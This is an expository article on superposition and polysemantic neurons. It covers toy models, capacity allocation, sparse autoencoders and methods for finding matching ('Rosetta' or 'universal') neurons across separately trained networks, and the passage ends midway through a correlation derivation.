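# Superposition and the Search for Matching Neurons Across Neural Networks

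## Why one neuron carries several features

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is JavaScript". Most features are absent from most inputs, so their representations can overlap and still rarely interfere with each other. The drawback is that many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Researchers constantly encounter such neurons when they try to explain a network one neuron at a time, or when they look for a neuron's counterpart in a separately trained network.

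### Neurons, activations and features

A network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector called the bias, and applies a nonlinear activation function to each coordinate separately. The usual activation function in this literature is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the layer's output, and its activation is its value for a given input.

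Variance and Pearson correlation describe how a neuron behaves over many inputs. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The Pearson correlation of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). It ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the fraction of the variance in one quantity that the best straight-line prediction from the other explains.

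Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one coherent feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Many other neurons are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats some examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in another image classifier, ResNet50. One neuron responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

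Neurons in language models seem harder to describe. The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons. GPT-4's short descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Some of the failures may reflect GPT-4's limits at describing neurons rather than the neurons themselves.

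One explanation starts from sparsity. A feature is sparse if it is zero, or absent, on most inputs. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. There are also many such features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives rough figures of thousands of dimensions per layer and millions of concepts that a network seems to represent.

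### The toy model

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so it is hard to check there whether overlap causes neurons to carry several features. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small models on synthetic data whose features they had chosen in advance.

Each input is a vector x of n numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The model multiplies x by a matrix W to get a hidden vector h = Wx with only m coordinates, where m is smaller than n. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is therefore the direction in which feature i pushes the hidden vector. The model then tries to rebuild the input with the same matrix transposed, a bias b and a ReLU:

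x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of the loss

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ stands in for how much feature i would matter to a real task.

A feature's direction can end up in one of three states. It can shrink to zero, in which case the model doesn't represent the feature, and the bias can at best supply the feature's average value. It can be at right angles to all the others, which gives the feature its own dimension. Or it can overlap with others.

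Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. In the linear case, as Elhage and colleagues show by adapting an older result on linear networks, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of full length. The second is interference, the error that one feature's activity causes in another's readout, and it grows with every overlap. The best linear model keeps the m most important features and discards the rest, however sparse the features are. A ReLU on the output changes the second sum. If only one feature is active and its direction has a negative overlap with another's, the other feature's readout is negative and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. Interference then hurts mainly when several features are active together, which is rare when features are sparse.

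As expected, the trained models represented more features when the data was sparser. With five features and two hidden units, a model trained on dense data represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) ran the same kind of model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. It dropped most features at 70% sparsity or less and kept all of them at 98% or more.

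The toy model's synthetic features are independent, but real features often are not. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons features share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" can share dimensions merely because they almost never occur together. The days of the week may share a plane because the network represents their cyclic order. The basic toy model covers only the first kind of sharing.

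### Two features in one hidden unit

The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a single hidden unit. Each feature is active with probability p, and its value when active is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The bias is zero for now.

One option is to store x₁ and drop x₂. The readout of x₁ is then exact, but the readout of x₂ is always zero, so its squared error is x₂² whenever x₂ is active. Since x₂ is active with probability p and the average of a squared uniform variable is 1/3, the expected squared error is p/3.

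The other option is to share the unit with weights +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The readouts are ReLU(h) for x₁ and ReLU(−h) for x₂. If only one feature is active, its readout is exact and the other's is zero. Errors arise only when both are active, which happens with probability p². If x₁ is the larger, its readout is x₁ − x₂ and the readout of x₂ is zero, so both are too small by x₂. In general, each feature's error is the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The squared errors of the two features therefore add up to 1/3 on average when both are active, and the expected squared error from sharing is p²/3.

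Sharing is therefore cheaper by a factor of p. At p = 0.05 it costs a twentieth of what dropping costs.

If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, dropping the second gives a loss of Ip/3, while having both share the neuron gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing gives the lower loss when I exceeds p/(2 − p).

| Probability p | Cost of dropping (I = 1) | Cost of sharing (I = 1) | Sharing wins when I exceeds |
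|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.111 |
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.0008 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |

By the same argument with the roles exchanged, once I rises above (2 − p)/p, which is 39 at p = 0.05, the loss is lower if the unit drops the first feature and represents only the second. Sharing is best in the wide band between the two limits, and this band widens as the features get rarer. Elhage and colleagues mapped it by training ten models at each of many settings, with the second feature's importance anywhere from 0.1 to 10, and compared the results with closed-form losses for the candidate solutions. The boundaries were sharp in both the trained models and the closed-form results.

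The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing. A bias lets the model output a dropped feature's average instead of zero, which lowers the loss from dropping it to p/3 − p²/4 and reduces the advantage of sharing at p = 0.05 from twentyfold to about nineteenfold. The list of candidates also omits a solution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), recounts a comment by Tom McGrath, who calculated the two-feature loss exactly and found a regime in which both weights are near 1/√2. The unit then holds the sum of the features, and each readout is their average. When the features are equally important, this solution's loss is also p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than that of the opposed weights once p exceeds 4/7. For sparse features, the opposed weights have a much lower loss.

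Most of the accuracy in recovering x₁ comes from the ReLU in the readout. The hidden unit has a correlation of 1/√2, about 0.71, with x₁, so the best linear readout explains only half of x₁'s variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout leaves a fraction 2p/(4 − 3p) of the variance unexplained, which is under 3% at p = 0.05. Shi and colleagues find the same contrast in this case for features that are either on or off. A layer can therefore represent a feature almost perfectly even when a unit's correlation with that feature is low.

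### From hidden units to neurons

The shared unit above is negative whenever x₂ is the larger feature, which a ReLU neuron's output can't be. If we apply a ReLU to h, we lose the information about x₂. Keeping it takes a second neuron with the opposite weights, and then sharing no longer saves a neuron. The toy model's hidden units are linear, and none of them is more meaningful than any other direction in the hidden space. We could rotate that space and undo the rotation in the readout, and we would have exactly the same model with different units.

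An element-wise activation function removes that freedom. A ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so we generally cannot cancel a rotation before the ReLU by rotating back after it. Elhage and colleagues call the coordinates along which the ReLU acts a privileged basis. The hidden layers inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, the running vector that all the transformer's layers read from and add to, does not. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it.

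Features can still share real neurons, though this takes more of them. In this arrangement, six features share four ReLU neurons, and each feature drives two neurons with weight 1. The features in each pair (A and A′, B and B′, C and C′) are unrelated but drive opposite halves of the layer.

| Neuron | Features in network 1 | Features in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C′ |
| 2 | A, B′, C′ | A, B′, C |
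| 3 | A′, B, C′ | A′, B, C |
| 4 | A′, B′, C | A′, B′, C′ |

A can be read in either network by adding neurons 1 and 2, subtracting neurons 3 and 4, halving the result and applying a ReLU. The B and C features cancel out of this sum. The readout fails only if A and A′ are active together, as in the two-feature case, which this arrangement repeats three times. No activation is negative, and every neuron is polysemantic.

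If the six features are independent and equally variable, feature A supplies a third of neuron 1's variance. The other two thirds are off-target interference, which is activity from features other than the one we want to read. A feature's isolation score is the ratio of target to interference in its cleanest neuron, here 0.5. The two networks hold the same six features equally well, but neuron 1 of the first has no match in the second. It correlates at 0.67 with three different neurons there, because it shares two of its three features with each, and at zero with the fourth. A network's mixing arrangement is which features it combines in which neurons, and how strongly. The task does not favor either of these two arrangements.

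Polysemanticity and superposition are different, although people often use the words interchangeably. Polysemanticity is the observation that one neuron responds to unrelated features, such as lipstick and wild boars. Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens, namely that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features on two neurons. If the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, there are no more features than neurons, and rotating back separates the features without loss. They therefore define superposition in terms of the directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond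 to several features, but neurons can also do this for other reasons.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

With one hidden unit the choices were few. For a layer of any size, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the question as one of dividing a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the square of the feature's overlap with itself, and the denominator is the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. A feature with its own dimension has capacity 1, and an ignored feature has capacity 0. Each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 in the two-feature example and 2/5 in the pentagon. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions.

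Capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout before the bias and ReLU. The 1/2 in the example is the same half of the variance described above.

Capacity allocation follows the economic rule of equal marginal benefit. At the minimum of the loss, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature with a fractional capacity, since otherwise shifting capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss further. A feature whose marginal benefit stays above that common level even at capacity 1 gets a full dimension, and one whose marginal benefit is below it even at capacity 0 gets nothing. Features share dimensions only if returns diminish as capacity grows; if returns increase, every feature ends at capacity 0 or 1.

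Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a model that must compute a weighted sum of squared features, with weights vᵢ as the importances. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is large for quantities that are usually near zero and occasionally far from it. If κ is 3 or less, no feature shares a dimension. If κ is above 3, a feature shares when its importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold that depends on the size of the budget. Suppose each feature takes the values +1/√p and −1/√p with probability p/2 each, and is otherwise zero. Its kurtosis is then 1/p. At p = 0.5, the kurtosis is 2 and no features share dimensions. At p = 0.05, the kurtosis is 20 and every feature with an importance between about a tenth of λ and λ gets part of a dimension.

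So the most important features tend to be represented cleanly, the middling ones mixed with others, and the least important not at all. I would not apply the cutoff at 3 to other models, because it is specific to this loss. Capacities determine how much room each feature gets but not which neurons provide it, since rotating W leaves every capacity unchanged.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

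Elhage and colleagues suspected that the polygons in the toy models were partly a quirk of the setting. Ivanov and colleagues have since proved that, in the toy model, the polygons follow from using up the capacity budget. If the features' capacities add up to the full number of dimensions, the features must fall into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. Within each group, the directions form a tight frame, meaning that they spread so evenly that no direction in the subspace is favoured. Opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons are all tight frames. The proof assumes that the budget is fully used, which is true of trained toy models in practice, but it does not show that training leads to this.

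In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) work out how many features can be active at once before the readout breaks down. They assume that features are either on or off, and require only that the readout be positive for exactly the active ones. For example, 50 features in 25 dimensions can have directions of length 1 that overlap by exactly 1/7 in every pair, some positively and some negatively. With k features active, the readout of an inactive feature can rise as high as k/7, and that of an active feature can sink as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. A bias can separate the two only if k/7 is the smaller number, which holds up to k = 3. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that these worst cases do occur in arrangements of this type, so three is the exact limit if every combination has to work. An illustration in the same paper nevertheless recovers six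 active features out of 50, because most combinations are not worst cases.

The difference between the worst case and the typical case grows with size. In the worst case, m dimensions can handle of the order of √m active features. When features switch on at random, almost every input works with up to the order of m/log n active features, where n is the total number of features. The typical limit is higher because the overlaps between features, each about 1/√m in size, have mixed signs and partly cancel. The overlaps from k active features therefore typically add up to about √(k/m) rather than k/√m. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) also gives the √(k/m) figure.

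The readout method matters here, as it did in the two-feature case. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and colleagues, also from 2026, that reading back every combination of k active features with a single linear map requires a width nearly proportional to k². Methods that search for the sparsest set of features consistent with h require a width proportional only to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

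*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) examined how trained toy models represent 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active on each input. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions close to zero, although all the features were statistically alike. Wider models represented more features, always more than they had dimensions, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. Only beyond that width did extra dimensions mainly reduce interference, and the loss then fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The critical width grows as the number of active features times log(total features/active features), which is about 265 here, up to a constant factor. When some features are rarer than others, the critical width rises and the most frequent features are represented first. The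 formulas treat overlaps between directions as random noise, so they are not theorems, but the trained models support this approximation well.

### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

All of these results take W as known. In a trained network we see the activations h and must estimate both the features and their directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, separate model that runs the toy model's compression backwards. It takes the activations of one layer, expands them into a much larger set of units, and rebuilds the activations from the few units that are active:

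f = ReLU(Eh + c)
ĥ = Df + d

E and D are matrices, c and d are biases, and each column of D is the direction that one unit contributes. In the basic version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a constant times the sum of the entries of f. The columns of D are held at length 1 so that shrinking f and scaling up D cannot lower the penalty. Training uses no labels, and researchers interpret each unit afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

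The earlier four-neuron layer shows why the penalty favours features over neurons. Suppose only A is active, with value 1, so the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). A dictionary with one unit per neuron rebuilds this perfectly, with two active units and a total activity of 2. A dictionary with one unit for each of the six features also rebuilds it perfectly, but with one active unit, whose direction is (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, and a total activity of √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction error is the same, so the feature dictionary has the lower total loss because its penalty is smaller.

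The right number of units for a real layer is not known in advance. The researcher sets the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, and different settings can give different dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe cases where a sparse autoencoder scores well while splitting one feature of the network across several units. They also cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A unit of a sparse autoencoder is therefore best called a recovered feature, an estimate of something in the network. An accurate reconstruction is not enough to show that the estimate is right, because quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations.

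## How matching neurons are found, and what early searches found

Researchers can compare neurons across networks without first estimating any features. They run the same inputs through both networks, record every neuron's activations, and look for pairs of neurons whose activations are high and low in the same places. A neuron with such a counterpart in a separately trained network is called a Rosetta neuron, after the Rosetta Stone. Searches differ mainly in their rule for what counts as a match, and different rules can select quite different neurons from the same data.

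### From shared inputs to a table of correlations

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied the procedure to pairs of language models and pairs of image models. All the models are transformers, and the neurons come from their feed-forward blocks. For each language pair, they ran both models on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large public text collection.

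Two language models often split the same text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up. The procedure records the byte position of every token boundary and keeps only the boundaries that both models share. For example, one model might split "JavaScript code" into "Java", "Script" and " code", while the other splits it into "JavaScript" and " code". They share the boundary after "JavaScript", which leaves two aligned spans. Each neuron in the first model has two activations in the first span, and the procedure averages them.

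Image models need a similar step because their activation grids can differ in size. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and has one activation per neuron for each patch. An image 224 pixels wide gives a 14 × 14 grid if the patches are 16 pixels wide, but a 16 × 16 grid if they are 14 pixels wide. The procedure resamples the smaller grid to the size of the larger one by averaging between neighbouring values. Each pair of image models consisted of a generator and a model that analyses images. A generator has activations only while it is producing an image, so Dravid and colleagues had it produce 50,000 images and then passed these through the other model.

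The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation of every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, over all aligned positions. Correlation ignores differences of scale, so a neuron whose activations are always ten times those of another has a correlation of 1 with it. The comparison covers all layers, so a neuron in an early layer of one model can match one in a later layer of the other. The language models had between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons each, so the correlation tables had between 1.6 billion and 4 trillion entries. Each comparison took from half an hour to a day on eight GPUs.

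### Which pairs survive

The last step keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, meaning two neurons that are each the other's most correlated counterpart. Suppose two networks have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The rule keeps A1 and B1 as a pair because their correlation, 0.92, is the highest value in both A1's row and B1's column. A2 also correlates most with B1, but B1 correlates more with A1, so A2 has no match. B2 has no match either, because it correlates most with A2, which correlates more with B1. A3 has no good counterpart, but the rule still pairs it with B3 because their correlation, 0.17, is the highest value in both A3's row and B3's column.

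The rule therefore dropped a pair with a correlation of 0.81 and kept one at 0.17. It depends only on rank, and Dravid and colleagues set no minimum correlation. The largest entry in any table is also the largest in its row and column, so the rule returns at least one pair for any two networks, however different.

A match also doesn't guarantee that the two neurons respond to a single feature. In the pair of four-neuron networks described earlier, every neuron responds to three features and correlates at 0.67 with three neurons in the other network. Small measurement errors would break these ties, and the rule would then keep at least one pair of polysemantic neurons that share two of their three features.

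A looser version keeps a pair if each neuron is among the other's k most correlated counterparts. With k = 2, the table above yields five pairs instead of two. Dravid and colleagues used k = 1 in their main experiments. To find neurons that three models share, they took one model as the reference and kept the neurons in it that had a match in both of the other models.

### Image networks trained from different starting points

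An early search of this kind compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers on the same photographs, using a slightly modified AlexNet, a well-known design from 2012. All four networks reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. Li and colleagues then compared channels in the same convolutional layer of different networks. A channel applies one filter at every position in the image, and they treated each channel as one neuron.

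They paired the neurons in two ways. In the first, they paired each neuron with its most correlated counterpart, even if several neurons then shared a partner. In the small table, A1 and A2 both go with B1. In the second, they gave every neuron its own partner, choosing the pairs that made the sum of the correlations as large as possible. A2 then goes with B2, and its correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.40.

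Li and colleagues also saw such drops in the real networks. They suggested that two networks can use different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one pairing leaves one of the six with an almost unrelated partner.

Even without the one-to-one restriction, many neurons had no good counterpart:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no counterpart above 0.5 |
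|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one neuron then explains only a quarter of the other's variance. Even so, only about 30 of the 384 neurons in the fourth layer met it. Correlation could miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures statistical dependence of any shape. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

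A neuron with no single counterpart may still correspond to a combination of neurons in the other network. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons gave a prediction error of 0.392, almost as low as the 0.372 with no penalty. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 with no penalty. Under the heaviest penalties, the error was around 0.5 in every layer. The three deeper layers had errors of 0.43 to 0.48 even with no penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed there or their fitting method had failed.

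They also grouped neurons from both networks into clusters by correlation. In one cluster, four neurons in one network and three in the other all responded to green objects. Overall, they concluded that networks share small subspaces, each spanned by a few neurons, but often divide a subspace among their neurons differently.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found even less agreement. It compared layers of networks with the same design but different random starting weights, using a similarity measure for whole sets of neurons. For deep networks, the similarity was almost zero.

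### A generative model as the hub

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher, 2023) introduced the term in its title. It studied eight vision models that differed in much more than their starting weights. Five analyse images: one was trained on class labels, one on images paired with text, and three on images alone. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, generate images.

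Each search compared the neurons of one generator with those of five other models. The generator produced 1,600 images from random noise, and the other models processed them. The matching rule was the mutual one with k = 5. A neuron in the generator counted as shared by a group of models if it had a match in every one of them. This method avoids comparing every pair of models, but it misses any feature for which the generator has no neuron, even if all five other models have one.

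Several generator neurons often had nearly the same activation maps, so the researchers also matched the generator's neurons with each other and merged those that were mutual neighbours. About 50 distinct concepts typically remained. For pictures of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, these included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, contours and shading. The figure of 50 counts merged groups under a permissive rule, so it is a poor guide to what fraction of neurons have counterparts.

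The matches helped reconstruct photographs. The researchers recorded the matched neurons' activation maps in the image-analysis models, then searched for a generator input that produced similar maps in the generator's matched neurons. They added this requirement to a standard reconstruction method and tested it on 5,000 photographs. Using matches from all five models raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel-level agreement with the original, from 13.99 to 15.42. The gain is modest, but accidental matches would be unlikely to produce it.

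### GPT-2 and the rotation baseline

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) also compared networks that differ only in their random seed, but used language models. They kept the architecture and training data the same because these conditions are the most favourable for finding matches. They studied five versions each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, and ran supporting experiments on Pythia-160M. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations were most correlated with it over 100 million tokens.

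High correlations can arise for uninteresting reasons. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best one may look good by luck. Many neurons may also respond to something as general as the start of a text, and then almost any of them will correlate with any other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline:

excessᵢ = average over the other models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

The first term is neuron i's highest correlation with a real neuron. The second is its highest correlation with a coordinate of a randomly rotated layer. To rotate a layer, they multiplied its activations by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate is a random weighted sum of all the layer's neurons. (They used a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, which is only approximately a rotation.) The rotated layer has as many coordinates as the original and carries the same information about the inputs, but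 its coordinates no longer correspond to individual neurons.

As a simplified example, suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, the width in GPT2-medium, and that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. If neuron i has an exact counterpart in this layer, its highest correlation is 1. Rotating the layer spreads that counterpart over all 4,096 coordinates, so each correlates with neuron i at about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude, and the highest correlation is about 0.06. Subtracting this from 1 gives an excess of about 0.94.

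If the second network already spreads the same signal over all its neurons, as a random rotation would, the highest correlation is about 0.06 both before and after rotation. The excess is then close to zero, even though a weighted sum of the neurons could recover the signal perfectly. A high excess therefore indicates that both networks represent the same signal in a single neuron, not just somewhere in the layer.

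Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a cutoff they did not claim was principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this criterion. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small, and they could not confidently explain why GPT2-small's was higher. A neuron with a good counterpart in one model usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the highest correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the best-matching model than in the worst-matching one.

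The percentages are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who applied a 0.5 cutoff to the raw correlation between two networks. Still, most neurons clearly fail the test even under favourable conditions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2 (2025)* used the same rotation baseline and 0.5 cutoff to track universal neurons in five GPT-2 Small models during training.

Before the activation function, the universal neurons' values were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect from a neuron that responds to one rare feature. The other neurons' values typically had skew near 0 and kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution. A sum of many independent features would have a similar distribution, but the similarity doesn't prove that a neuron is such a sum.

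Many universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to one word, some to a comma just before the current token, and others to medical text. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons had near duplicates in their own network. In GPT2-medium, they counted 105 neurons for the token that marks the beginning of a text. Very few of the duplicates had the same weights. One explanation they considered is that the duplicates all represent the same common feature, but each also represents different rarer features. Another is that each computes the same feature with some independent error, which averaging reduces.

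Duplicates matter for the choice of matching rule. Suppose the rotation baseline is 0.15 for all three neurons of network A in the small table. The four rules then give these results:

| Rule | Used by | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most correlated counterpart | Li and colleagues | B1 | B1 | B3 |
| One-to-one, largest total | Li and colleagues | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Most correlated counterpart, excess above 0.5 | Gurnee and colleagues | B1 | B1 | none |
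| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | Dravid and colleagues | B1 | none | B3 |

The last two rules agree on A1 but disagree on A2 and A3. The excess rule accepts a near duplicate such as A2 and rejects a weak pair such as A3 and B3, while the mutual rule does the opposite. The number of universal neurons can therefore differ a good deal from the number of Rosetta neurons, even for the same two networks.

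### Controls for the mutual rule

The mutual rule always returns some pairs, so Dravid and colleagues needed to know how many it returns when there are no real matches. They first ran the full procedure on untrained networks, with random weights from three different seeds. They found very few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with network size. In trained networks the number does rise with size, so the larger pool of candidates can't fully explain the increase.

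For a second control, they kept the trained networks but shuffled the input positions of one. Each neuron kept the same set of activation values, but every correlation now compared responses to unrelated pieces of text or image. They used three random orders at each model size. The rule found only about 20 to 100 pairs, and the number again did not grow steadily with model size.

That number is lower than one might expect. If the entries in an n × n table were independent random numbers, each would have a 1/(2n − 1) chance of being the largest of the 2n − 1 entries in its row and column, so the expected number of mutual pairs would be n²/(2n − 1), or about half of all neurons. The shuffled tables had far fewer, probably because neurons within a network are correlated with one another. Their rows in the table are then similar, so many neurons have the same few most correlated counterparts,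 and few pairs can be mutual.

The shuffled count is good evidence that most matches depend on the two networks responding to the same inputs, but I would not read it as the number of spurious pairs in the real data. Shuffling destroys every relation between the networks, including weak and general ones, such as a shared tendency to be more active early in a text. When the inputs are aligned, these relations can make two otherwise different neurons mutual nearest neighbours. The rotation baseline of Gurnee and colleagues is better suited here because it keeps these general relations and removes only the neuron axes. Requiring a minimum correlation would also exclude the weakest pairs.

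The matches also depend on the amount of data. Dravid and colleagues compared one pair of language models, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, using increasing numbers of tokens, from 1,000 to 100 million. The set of matched neurons changed less with each increase, and they chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation.

Small samples are unreliable because unrelated neurons can correlate by chance. Over N independent positions, the typical size of such a correlation is about 1/√N. With 1,000 positions this is 0.03, and the highest of half a million such correlations is about 0.16, close to the value for A3 and B3 above. With 10 million positions, the highest is below 0.002. Real data requires larger samples, because neighbouring tokens are related and some neurons are rarely active. A neuron that is active once in a million tokens has only about ten active positions in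 a sample of 10 million.

In the image experiments, the set of matches had nearly stopped changing by 50,000 images. All of these images were generated, though, and a model trained on photographs might respond to them differently. Dravid and colleagues checked this by matching neurons between two image-analysis models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, once on real images and once on generated ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set gave about 93% as many matches as the real one. Roughly 80% of all the matches found in either set appeared in both, which implies that about 86% of the matches on real images also appeared on generated ones.

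## The view that a match requires one dominant feature

The matching procedure finds neurons that behave alike in two networks, but it doesn't show why they do. Dravid and colleagues propose that a neuron has a good counterpart when one feature supplies most of its activity. If that feature also dominates a neuron in the other network, the activity of the two neurons rises and falls together. A neuron that mixes many features lacks a good counterpart, because the other network has probably mixed those features differently. They base this argument on a simple model of a neuron, which gives a formula for how strongly two neurons should correlate.

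### The isolation score

The model writes a neuron's activation, measured from its average, as a weighted sum of features:

hⱼ = aⱼ₁z₁ + aⱼ₂z₂ + … + noise

Here zᵣ is the value of feature r on the current input, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The loading aⱼᵣ measures how strongly feature r drives neuron j. It summarises the effect of everything between the input and the neuron, and is not a weight that we could look up in the network.

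Suppose we want to read "this text is JavaScript" from neuron j. JavaScript is then the target feature, and all the other features supply the off-target interference. The noise term covers any variation in the neuron that the listed features leave out. Dravid and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated with each other and with the noise, so the variances simply add up, and each feature contributes the square of its loading. The ratio of the target's variance to all the rest is

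sⱼᵣ = aⱼᵣ² / (σ² + Σₖ≠ᵣ aⱼₖ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The isolation score of feature r, written sᵣ, is the highest value of this ratio in any neuron, and that neuron is the feature's cleanest. Radio engineers compare a wanted signal with interference and noise in the same way.

A score of 1 means the target accounts for half of the variance in its cleanest neuron. In general, a target with score s accounts for s/(1 + s) of that variance, so a score of 4 means 80% and a score of 0.25 means 20%.

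The isolation score depends on single neurons, unlike the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues defined. In the four-neuron layer described earlier, feature A has a capacity of 1/2 but supplies only a third of the variance in its cleanest neuron. If we rotated the layer until one coordinate pointed in A's direction, A would supply half of that coordinate's variance. A's isolation score would rise from 0.5 to 1, while its capacity would stay the same.

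Two features with scores above 1 cannot have the same cleanest neuron. Suppose JavaScript and medical text did. JavaScript's score is above 1, so it contributes more variance to the neuron than everything else combined, and therefore more than medical text. By the same reasoning, medical text contributes more than JavaScript, which is a contradiction.

This works only if the scores are strictly above 1. In the earlier two-feature example, the hidden unit x₁ − x₂ has no noise and gives both features a score of exactly 1. The proof shows that a layer can't have more features with scores above 1 than it has neurons, but one feature can still dominate several neurons.

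### From isolation to correlation

Now take two networks and the cleanest neuron for the same feature in each. Let h, a and s be the activation, loading and score in the first network, and h′, a′ and s′ those in the second. Both loadings are positive. Pearson correlation ignores differences of scale, so we can divide each activation by its loading:

h/a = z + ε
h′/a′ = z + ε′

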